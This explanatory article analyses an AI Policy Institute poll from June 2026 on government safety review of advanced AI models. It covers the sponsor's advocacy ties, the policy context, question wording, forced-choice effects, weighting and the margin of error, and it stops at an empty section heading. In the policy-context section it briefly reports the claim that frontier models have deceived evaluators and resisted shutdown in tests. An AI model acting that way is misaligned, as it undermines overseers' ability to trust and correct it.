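# The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 Poll on Government Review of Advanced AI Models

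## The poll and the debate it entered

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank in Washington, asked 1,007 likely US voters how the government should oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Sixty-eight percent preferred that the government formally review those models before companies can release them widely. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that preference among 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents.

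Respondents chose between two approaches that AIPI described to them. Under "safety review", the government would create a formal review process. Under "light-touch oversight", it would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would step in mainly after problems occurred. Sixty-eight percent chose safety review, 20% chose light-touch oversight, and 12% answered "not sure". The 68% reflects a preference for review over that particular alternative, and might well have been different if AIPI had asked about review alone or offered a different alternative.

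Pollsters call this kind of question a forced choice because it asks people to pick one of two options, though here they could also decline to pick. The format is useful because people readily agree to a proposal presented alone, and a forced choice makes them weigh it against an alternative. The drawback is that the result depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the same survey, gives an example. In that survey, 57% chose a ban on all new data centers when the alternative was local data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose the same ban when the alternative was data centers with safety guardrails.

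The poll surveyed likely voters, meaning people the pollster expects to vote in the next election, so its results don't cover adults who tend not to vote. Of AIPI's respondents, 95% reported voting in 2024. AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. If chance in who was sampled were the only source of error, a reported percentage would fall within 4.2 points of the true figure for all likely voters about 95 times in 100. Chance of that kind cannot explain a gap as wide as 68% to 20%. But the margin of error doesn't account for slanted question wording, or for any differences between people who sign up for online surveys and people who don't. It also applies only to the whole sample, and the percentages for each party are less certain because they are based on fewer people.

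### Who AIPI is

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 and still runs it. The launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, is unusually frank about the purpose of its polling. AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill the gap. It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, and promised to "pressure lawmakers to take action". In the first poll, which the survey company YouGov conducted for AIPI, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up.

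A research body that sets out to demonstrate a finding is in an awkward position. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now uses more reserved language. Its website calls it an independent research organisation that tracks public opinion, studies policy and briefs officials and journalists. But its position has not softened much. *New Polling* (2026), an AIPI release from early in the year, described the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". AIPI was concerned about catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

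Colson also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, a separate non-profit that lobbies and that AIPI calls a "sister advocacy organization". This split is common in Washington. AIPI's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) describes the institute as a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities, which US law allows to do only a limited amount of lobbying. According to Legis1, a service that follows Congress, the Network reported spending $349,000 on lobbying through the third quarter of 2025, its first year of federal lobbying, and its agenda included testing protocols for advanced AI systems, a subject close to that of the June 2026 question.

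The two organisations associate publicly. When AIPI released polls of competitive Senate states and House districts in early 2026, it quoted Mark Beall, the Network's president of government affairs, on what the results meant. Beall concluded, "that's why we need AI legislation now".

The public record of AIPI's funding is incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn to make. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer, a founding engineer of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $1,635,000 for AIPI, the second-largest sum on the list. The fund warned that some of its recommendations might never become grants, but AIPI had already received $200,000 as an early award. Most of the other names on the list are organisations and researchers working on AI safety, which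 suggests that AIPI is part of the same community.

A sponsor with a cause can shape a poll's findings without falsifying anything, because it decides what to ask about, which words to use, which alternative to set beside the option it favours, which number to promote and whether to publish at all. Respondents react to the question as it is put to them, often on a subject they have thought little about. In the data-center result, an honest change of alternative moved the answer by 19 points among the same respondents on the same two days. AIPI wrote the questions for the June poll, reviewed them internally, ran the survey and wrote the report on it, so no outsider checked the questionnaire for the influence of the organisation's views.

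In AIPI's favor, it published the wording of every question along with the answers, which many sponsors do not do. The review question opened with a warning about red tape and slower American innovation. AIPI also says it used "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items", a claim readers can check against the published text. AIPI's commitments are a good reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers.

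### How government review reached the agenda

A year and a half before the poll, federal policy was moving away from government review of AI. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate their models' safety. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

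A single model, Claude Mythos Preview, changed the mood. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing, a security effort that gave the new model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained the reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at security research that software makers needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

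Anthropic's decision did not bind other companies. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos, and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. If such models were dangerous enough to hold back, the decision to do so would fall to competing companies, each with its own reasons to release them. This naturally raised the question of whether the government should have a say.

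On May 4 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government vetting of AI models before their release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) relayed the story and called the idea "a sharp reversal of the previous hands-off approach". Officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, which would design an oversight process, with a formal government review among the options. They had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan. Axios, citing the Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. The distinction between reviewing a model and being able to block it recurs throughout the debate, and AIPI's 68% question did not specify whether review would include that power.

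The comparison with medicines came from the administration too. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested on May 6 that companies should release future models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can be sold in the United States. Five weeks later, AIPI's question attributed a similar suggestion to unnamed officials. An opponent of review might still object to the comparison, since people are used to the idea of drug approval.

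On June 2, eight days before AIPI's fieldwork began, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give the government early access to some of their most capable models, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ben Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an opponent of regulation, observed in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order did not impose an FDA-style "heavy-handed review process".

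When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) conducted its poll, the government had just considered several forms of oversight and chosen a voluntary one. Whether to go further was still under debate, and AIPI's report presents both sides. Skeptics of regulation say AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses operate at a larger scale. They argue that regulating too early would forfeit those gains and give China an advantage. Supporters of regulation respond that frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. They add that failures people can tolerate today would be unacceptable in systems that run critical infrastructure or defense.

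Much of this dispute is about how large the dangers are and how much a review would slow companies down. A poll cannot settle either question, but it can show whether a politician who backed review would be going against most voters, which matters a good deal in a midterm election year.

### From toplines to headlines

AIPI published the results in three parts. The toplines, a 13-page document, list 35 questions with the percentage of respondents giving each answer, overall and in each party group. They are the closest thing to raw results that most readers will see. A separate set of tables gives more detail, and a 16-page report, *The AI Safety Majority*, presents AIPI's interpretation.

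The 68% figure made the news, but AIPI led its report with the 86% who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" and the 78% who preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The 68% appears in the report as one line in a chart comparing eight questions about federal oversight. Its breakdown by party is in the toplines.

On June 29, Fernando Cervantes Jr. of USA TODAY put the 68% figure near the top of a story that the Miami Herald and other papers also ran. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the party figures, the dates, the sample of 1,007 likely voters, the margin of error and the June 2 order. It reports that 68% "would support" a formal review process but omits that they were choosing it over light-touch oversight.

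720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), an iHeartRadio item published the same day, reported the 68% of likely voters as "68% of Americans" and described the actual sample further down. In the trade press, Conor Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) also replaced likely voters with Americans, in its headline. This difference could affect the figure. Young adults vote less often than older adults, so a sample of likely voters tends to contain fewer of them, and those in AIPI's survey were less supportive of oversight. On the related question of whether review should be required or voluntary, 50% of respondents aged 18 to 34 wanted it required, compared with 65% of the whole sample. A poll of all adults might therefore have found somewhat lower support for formal review as well.

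The 720 The Voice item also presented the poll as evidence of "a shift in attitudes" among Republicans, who had supposedly been more skeptical of government intervention in AI. One survey cannot show a shift, and in AIPI's first poll, in July 2023, Republicans already favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by two to one.

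## What respondents were asked

The 68% comes from question 15 of a 35-question survey. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) told respondents that some officials had warned "that too much AI regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation", while others had suggested that the most advanced AI models might need a safety review like the one new drugs go through before sale. AIPI then asked respondents to choose between "light-touch oversight" (20%) and "safety review" (68%). The other 12% were not sure.

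The two approaches differ in who checks the models (the companies or the government) and when the government steps in (after problems occur or before wide release). Neither option fitted respondents who wanted the law to require companies to test their models before release, or those who trusted independent auditors more than either companies or the government. They had to pick the option that seemed nearer or say they were not sure. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, attacked a different AI poll for "leading questions and false choices". The criticism about false choices has some merit here too, because many policies fall between formal government review and waiting for something to go wrong.

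So the 68% measures preference for safety review over light-touch oversight, not support for safety review itself. Some of those respondents would support it whatever the alternative, some would rather have something stricter, and some may not think much of either option. Later in the same survey, 21% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards. Many of them presumably chose safety review in question 15 because it was the stricter option available. The 20% who preferred light-touch oversight may also include people who would find a formal review acceptable.

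The survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures preference and support separately. Respondents see two regulatory proposals side by side, which differ in features such as whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules. They pick the proposal they prefer, then rate how strongly they support or oppose each one, so a respondent can prefer one proposal while opposing both.

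AIPI did not ask for ratings in question 15, but three questions earlier it had asked about formal review alone. There, 65% supported it, 19% opposed it and 15% were not sure. Those figures are very close to 68%, 20% and 12%, which is good evidence that the forced choice did not create the majority. (The match is less neat underneath: Democrats were 12 points more favorable in the forced choice.)

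### The labels and the drug comparison

Only one option has the word "safety" in its label. People who want less regulation use the phrase "light-touch" themselves, so it is hardly an insult, but the description under it includes the approach's main drawback, that the government mostly acts after problems occur. The description of safety review includes no drawback. AIPI put the case against review in the opening, and put it rather weakly. "Too much" regulation is undesirable by definition, so a respondent could agree with the warning and still think that a review of the most advanced models was not too much.

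The drug comparison makes an unfamiliar idea easier to understand, since few people know what testing an AI model involves but most know that the government checks medicines before pharmacies sell them. It also suggests a power to refuse approval, which the "safety review" option does not mention. The comparison might have raised support among people who trust drug regulators and lowered it among people who think they are slow. AIPI did not ask a version of the question without it, and the earlier question on formal review also compared AI to "other products that could affect public safety", so the two results cannot show how respondents would have answered without any comparison.

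The Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk, has used the same analogy and got a similar result. In its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about 73% of respondents wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals".

### Eight wordings of federal oversight

AIPI asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices. For each of the other three, AIPI described a single proposal, gave an argument for it and an argument against it, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. The table lists the questions from lowest to highest support.

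| No. | Format | What the oversight option involved | Alternative or objection | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Support or oppose | Government experts test models for national-security risks before release | Too much influence over private companies; slower development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| 16 | Forced choice | Government sets safety standards and evaluates companies against them | Companies set standards and evaluate themselves | 62% | 24% | 14% |
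| 12 | Support or oppose | Formal safety review before release | Red tape; slower innovation; too much official control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| 13 | Forced choice | Companies must submit models for government review before release | Companies may choose government testing | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| 15 | Forced choice | Formal government review before wide release | Companies mostly test their own models; government mainly acts after problems | 68% | 20% | 12% |
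| 14 | Forced choice | Government more actively reviews models for serious risks before release | No new review requirements; help companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| 31 | Support or oppose | A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Slower innovation; too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| 26 | Forced choice | Mandatory safety measures and security standards | No regulation of AI systems; users bear responsibility for illegal activity | 78% | 8% | 14% |

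The eight results measure different opinions. The two proposals with the most support would not necessarily involve government review before release. Among respondents, 78% chose mandatory standards, and 71% supported a bill that would require companies to test their own models.

In question 15, only 20% of respondents wanted to rely mostly on companies to test their models, yet 71% supported that bill, under which companies do the testing. The answers are compatible because the bill makes testing a legal duty. But they suggest that many people who chose formal government review might also have accepted compulsory company testing. AIPI never asked respondents to choose between those two, though that choice is much closer to what legislators would actually debate than the one in question 15.

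Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative offered, and most respondents chose even strict regulation over none. In question 26, 78% chose the proposed policy and 8% chose no regulation of AI systems at all. An earlier AIPI poll offered a similar alternative to a far stricter package, which combined safety standards with approval from a government board before deployment. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose the package and 7% chose no regulation. The polls were separate, so the five-point difference in support may mean little, but requiring government approval is a very large addition to a policy and apparently lost it few supporters.

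Support for voluntary oversight also varied with the question. In June, 22% chose voluntary review when the alternative was required review. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) later reported on its *Media* page that three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump and six AI companies signed. The pledge differs from a testing program, and Trump's name will have attracted some people and repelled others. Still, neither figure alone proves that voters like or reject voluntary measures.

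The lowest support in the table, 59%, was for the national-security tests. This is a little surprising, because AIPI described the tests as something the government was already working on with companies, and it named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the risks. The critics' warning about government influence over private companies may have reduced support. This was also the survey's first question about AI, and support over the next few questions was 65%, 65%, 69%, 68% and then 62%. Respondents may have been warming to the idea, or may have liked the later proposals better.

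### The same ban with two different alternatives

At the end of the survey, AIPI asked three questions in a row about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The answers show most clearly how an alternative changes a result.

In the first question, respondents chose between allowing data centers in their community with no AI-specific regulation and not allowing new ones at all. They preferred the ban by 57% to 21%, with 22% not sure. In the second, they chose between data centers without AI rules and data centers whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, and preferred guardrails by 73% to 6%. In the third, they chose between the ban and data centers with guardrails. They preferred data centers with guardrails by 47% to 38%, with 15% not sure.

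The first and third questions described the ban in identical words. From the first to the third, support for the ban fell by 19 points and "not sure" fell by 7, while support for allowing data centers rose by 26 points, from 21% to 47%.

Support for a ban depended on the alternative, so no single figure is the real level of support. About 38% of respondents preferred a ban even to regulated data centers, and roughly another 19% preferred it only to unregulated ones.

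AIPI publicised the result carelessly. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that a data center draws "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". When respondents could refuse the data center, 47% supported it. The majority appeared only in the second question, where both options allowed data centers.

The 19-point fall also reflects more than opinions of AI safety rules, because the guardrails could include worker retraining and transition support. The ban's position changed too, from second to first in the printed toplines.

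The swing was even larger between two questions about AI itself. In both, respondents could choose a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. In its report, AIPI sensibly interprets the 63% as mostly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" rather than a call for prohibition.

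The same reading must apply to some of the 68% in question 15, who may have been rejecting the idea of waiting for problems more than endorsing formal review. It cannot apply to all or nearly all of them, because 65% supported formal review when AIPI offered no alternative. The survey does not show how formal review would do against a more attractive alternative, such as mandatory company testing with outside audits. A 19-point drop would reduce its support from 68% to 49%, but nothing in the survey shows that the drop would be that large.

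### Statements to agree with

AIPI used an agree-or-disagree format for only three items, all about keeping AI under control, including one on the "off switch". None of the eight oversight questions used that format.

This format is prone to acquiescence bias, meaning that some respondents agree with a statement whatever they actually think. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys in AI research, lists this problem first. AIPI presented the three statements without opposing arguments, and 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with each.

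One of them shows how much a question's format can matter. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The temporary ban on more powerful systems is a similar policy, which 63% chose over no regulation and 21% chose over mandatory standards. The two policies differ in that "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's systems", and making something illegal sounds harsher than agreeing that companies should not do it. Even so, anyone who quoted the 82% as support for halting AI development would have to explain why only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards.

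### What came before question 15

In the formal-review question, AIPI told respondents that White House officials "are considering an executive order" to make safety review more formal. This was out of date by June 10, because Trump had signed the voluntary order on June 2.

The phrase had been accurate a few weeks before. While the order was pending, Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, used almost the same words in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, which announced the group's own poll. AIPI probably drafted its question in May and did not update it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* describes the signed order as one that "modestly increases oversight", so respondents were judging a stronger measure than the one the president had just signed.

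This mistake probably didn't change the total much. Most people do not follow executive orders on AI closely, and a respondent who had heard about the signing could have assumed that another order was coming. Mentioning the White House may have mattered more, since it can lead people to answer based on their opinion of Trump. Question 15 refers only to "officials", not to the White House or an order, so opinions of Trump are less likely to affect its answers.

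The order of the questions is a more serious concern. Respondents answered four questions in a row about government oversight of AI before they reached question 15. In two of those, including the one just before question 15, AIPI listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Question 15 itself mentions no dangers, but respondents who had just read that list would have had it in mind when choosing between reviewing models first and stepping in after problems occur.

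AIPI had also repeated the case against review. By question 15, respondents had read that review could slow American AI development, create red tape and give officials too much control. But the dangers they read about were more vivid and specific than these abstract costs, so I expect them to remember the list of weapons longer than the phrase "red tape".

Question 14 may also have influenced answers to question 15, because someone who had just chosen to "focus more on AI safety review" would have felt inconsistent turning down an option called "safety review". The two results are 69% and 68%.

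In ten questions, AIPI asked respondents which "approach" they preferred, and the toplines list the winning option second in all ten. If respondents saw the options in that order, anyone who carelessly clicked the second answer every time would count as a supporter of oversight in all five forced choices in the table. AIPI claims "neutral ordering", which may mean that it shuffled the options on screen, and it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Careless clicking would have to be extremely common to produce a lead of 48 points.

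### Whether AIPI split the sample

The AI Policy Institute states in its methodology that it tested several topics "using split-sample experiments", and it points to the eight oversight wordings for the results. In a split-sample experiment, each respondent is randomly assigned one version of a question so that the pollster can measure the effect of wording or order. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the version they saw.

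The published numbers do not fit that description. If the sample had been split between two versions, each would have about 500 respondents. The crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026), which break the answers down by group, show 1,007 respondents for seven of the eight questions, including all three on data centers, and 1,006 for the other. Practically everyone therefore answered every version, one after another. AIPI may have split the sample in some way that the tables do not record, but it did not give the eight wordings to separate groups.

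Respondents answered similar questions in a row, which weakens comparisons between their answers. People tend to try to be consistent in this situation, which could make the eight results look more alike than they would have in separate samples. On the data-center questions, people trying to be consistent would have been less likely to change their answers, so the 19-point fall might be an underestimate. But respondents who saw three versions in quick succession would almost certainly have noticed that the guardrails were what varied, and may have given them more weight than they otherwise would.

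### How far wording can move opinion on AI

Experiments with random assignment confirm that framing affects attitudes to AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, describes one such experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Respondents who read about AI as a form of social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference by themselves.

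Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied a subject closer to that of the AIPI poll in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment, and the positive account lowered support for regulating AI. This result makes it more plausible that a list of weapons could also change opinions about regulation.

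The best example of how much wording can affect poll results is Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. Several organisations polled on it within a few months and got very different results.

In July 2024, AIPI found 59% of California voters in favor of SB 1047, a state bill to regulate AI, and 20% against, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). In August, the polling firm Bold Decision found 28% in favor and 46% against among 1,005 likely voters in the state. The wording of Bold Decision's poll explains most of the reversal. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes that wording in full. Respondents read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that small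 startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for failing to obey "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. They read no argument in favor of the bill.

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted the governor to sign the bill, which the group co-sponsored.

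These polls differed in more than their wording. The 80% came from a national poll, and Bold Decision offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose. But results ranging from 28% to 80% on a single bill are a reason to be cautious about any one of them, particularly on a subject most voters had not thought about before the pollster raised it.

In September 2024 AIPI improved its approach by writing a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported SB1047 and 25% opposed it after reading arguments from both sides. Support was no lower than in AIPI's July poll, but opposition was five points higher.

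The effect was larger when voters were asked whose arguments they agreed with. Supporters of the bill led by 57% to 16% when AIPI asked this earlier, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, and by 54% to 28% in the joint poll. Supporters lost three points and opponents gained 12, so a better statement of the opposing case seems mainly to have won over people who had been undecided. Winning over undecided people would not have changed the result of question 15, since safety review would have won by 68% to 32% even if all 12% who were not sure had chosen light-touch oversight.

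Support for testing also seems to persist after longer exposure to both sides. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy in a survey that took about 20 minutes. The University of Maryland reports that 77% to 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing, more than for the arguments against it, and that 79% then favored requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use. Those programs make decisions about people and are not frontier models, so the result is better evidence of support for testing before use in general than for the particular review in AIPI's question.

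### Does the majority survive every wording?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) acknowledges on the report's web page that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question", but argues that a majority supports oversight however the question is worded. Support never fell below 59%, and supporters always outnumbered opponents by at least five to two.

On every question, more than twice as many respondents chose or supported oversight as rejected it. The narrowest result was 59% to 23%, slightly more than five to two. This consistency is informative because AIPI varied the alternative offered, the objection raised, the body doing the testing and how compulsory the oversight was.

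AIPI wrote all eight wordings, and none resembles the hostile question that turned opinion against the California bill. Two of the five forced choices don't include the objections AIPI describes when it says it paired each option "against its strongest objection". The question on required and voluntary review contains no objection to either. Neither does the question that produced the 78%, where respondents read about bioweapons and AI evading human control but nothing about costs, delays or competition with China.

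Question 15 also doesn't mention China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, concluded from its own survey that the prospect of China leading the world in AI "can soften support for restrictions". But AIPI's question 14 mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, and 69% still chose safety review, so leaving China out of question 15 may not have raised support much.

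AIPI goes further than the evidence when it writes that "the same majority prefers binding oversight" across framings, parties, age groups and genders. The tables do not show whether it was the same people each time. Since 68% of respondents chose safety review and 65% chose required review, the share who chose both could be anywhere from 33% to 65%.

There also wasn't always a majority in every age group. Among the 215 respondents aged 18 to 34, 44% supported formal review and 35% opposed it, while 49% favored government-led standards and 46% favored the mandatory testing bill. In question 15, 53% chose safety review, and in question 26, where the alternative was no regulation, 75% chose mandatory standards. Each figure could be several points off because the group is small, but the range from 44% to 75% is wide enough to suggest that the youngest voters' answers depended on the wording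 much more than the national totals did.

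## How the sample was drawn and how precise it is

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found its respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace where researchers buy access to members of online survey panels. Pollsters call these panels opt-in because people choose to join them, usually in return for small rewards. AIPI does not say which panels its respondents belonged to, what they earned, or how many people started the survey but did not finish it.

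For a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from a nearly complete list, such as all home addresses, and so knows each person's chance of selection. For an opt-in panel, those chances are mostly unknown, though they are zero for people who never join one and high for people who take surveys very often. AIPI had to correct for this afterward, and the corrections affect both the 68% figure and its precision.

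### Who counted as a likely voter

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls its respondents likely voters but publishes no rule for deciding who qualifies. Pollsters often identify likely voters by asking people whether they plan to vote or how regularly they have voted before. The 35 questions in AIPI's toplines include one about whether respondents voted in 2024, but none about whether they plan to vote.

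After weighting, 95% of respondents reported voting in the last presidential election. But AIPI asked only those who reported voting which candidate they had chosen, and just 823 people, or 82% of the sample, got that question. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 394 of them chose Kamala Harris, 368 chose Donald Trump and 61 chose someone else. That leaves about 183 of AIPI's "likely voters", or 18%, who either had not voted or weren't sure whether they had.

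AIPI doesn't publish its weights, so we can only infer them. For nonvoters to shrink from 18% of the sample to 5% after weighting, the average nonvoter must have counted about a quarter as much as the average voter. AIPI may have screened people with a question it left out of the toplines, admitted some who hadn't voted in 2024, and then reduced their influence. Or it may have taken people more or less as they came and relied on the weights to make them resemble an electorate. In that case, "likely voters" would be a more accurate description of the weighted sample than of the people polled.

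Giving nonvoters less weight changed the headline figure a little. Among the 245 respondents who did not vote or who chose a minor candidate, 52% preferred safety review, compared with 77% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters. If the three groups had been weighted by their raw numbers, the total would have been about 65%. Giving nonvoters less weight is reasonable in a poll of likely voters, but AIPI should explain how it chose the weight.

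### Weights and attention checks

AIPI weighted the sample on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting counts some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on those traits. The average weight of a group's members is the group's share of the sample after weighting divided by its share of the people interviewed.

| Group | People interviewed | Share of interviews | Share after weighting | Average weight |
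|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not vote in 2024, or not sure | 183 | 18% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Black | 185 | 18% | 11% | 0.6 |
| White | 702 | 70% | 71% | 1.0 |
| Men | 474 | 47% | 48% | 1.0 |
| College graduates | 320 | 32% | 37% | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 55 | 5% | 11% | 2.0 |

AIPI interviewed only 55 Hispanic respondents and gave each about double weight, so a few unusual respondents could noticeably change the result for that group.

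Weighting also corrects only for the traits the pollster weights on. The pollster has to assume that, say, a 70-year-old college graduate who takes online surveys thinks about AI much as other graduates of that age do. This is a bigger assumption for a poll about technology than for most polls, because panel members may well be more comfortable with software than people who never join panels. If that makes them more relaxed about AI, true support for review could be higher than 68%. They could also have read more about the dangers, in which case true support could be lower.

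AIPI gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right. It does not say how many people failed or how much it reduced their weight. YouGov (2024) was stricter in a survey for the advocacy group AJP Action, removing people who skipped too many questions, gave poor written answers or finished much too quickly.

### The margin of error

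For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage written as a decimal and n is the number of people. Pollsters usually quote the margin at p = 0.5, where it is widest. For AIPI's 1,007 respondents, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/1007), or about 3.1 percentage points.

AIPI reports 4.2. Weighting probably explains the difference, since it makes estimates less stable by giving some people's answers more influence than others'. Pollsters measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance of an estimate. A common approximation, given in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guidance on opt-in samples (AAPOR 2016), is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Weighting multiplies the margin of error by the square root of the design effect.

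Dividing the two margins, 4.2 by 3.09, gives 1.36, and squaring that gives a design effect of about 1.85 for AIPI's poll. Dividing the 1,007 interviews by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 545, so if AIPI calculated its margin in this way, its poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

The margin of error for the 68% support for safety review is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/545), or 3.9 points, slightly narrower than it would be at 50%. The range is therefore roughly 64% to 72%. The 48-point lead over light-touch oversight has a wider margin, about 7 points with the same effective sample, because a person who switches between the two options lowers one share and raises the other.

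A design effect of 1.85 is fairly ordinary for this kind of poll. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January survey of 2,830 likely voters, report a margin of error of 2.4 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.7. YouGov's *Havana Syndrome* (2025), a survey of 1,145 adult citizens, reports a standard deviation of 0.886 for its weights, from which the formula gives a design effect of 1.79.

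Giving nonvoters less weight explains only a small part of AIPI's figure. That correction alone would have produced a design effect of about 1.1, as would the correction for race alone. Most of the remainder probably comes from respondents who belonged to several over- or under-represented groups at once, and from the penalty for failing attention checks. Nobody outside AIPI can separate these two effects without the weights.

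AIPI deserves some credit for reporting a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points instead of the 3.1 that the simple formula gives. AAPOR warns that this formula understates the margin for most surveys of people or households.

### What the margin leaves out

With an opt-in sample, even the allowance for chance assumes that the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased, as AAPOR explains. If panel members differ from other voters in ways that the weights miss, the whole range is centered on the wrong value.

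For this reason, AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows pollsters to give a margin of error for an opt-in sample only if they describe in detail the model behind it, how they validated the model's assumptions and how they calculated the figure. Otherwise they should state that they are not providing a measure of precision. AIPI gives the 4.2 margin of error and the confidence level without any of that explanation. It also doesn't disclose how it defined the population or where its weighting targets came from, both of which AAPOR expects. It does disclose the dates, the supplier, the use of opt-in panels and the full question wording.

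Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that polls report a "total margin of error" covering every source of error, based on the mean square error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The standard error of AIPI's 68%, which measures chance variation, is about 2 points. Nobody has measured the bias in AIPI's sample, but if it could be as much as 5 points, for illustration, the combined figure would be √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points. Almost all of that would come from bias, which interviewing more people from the same panels would not reduce.

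### Careless and false answers

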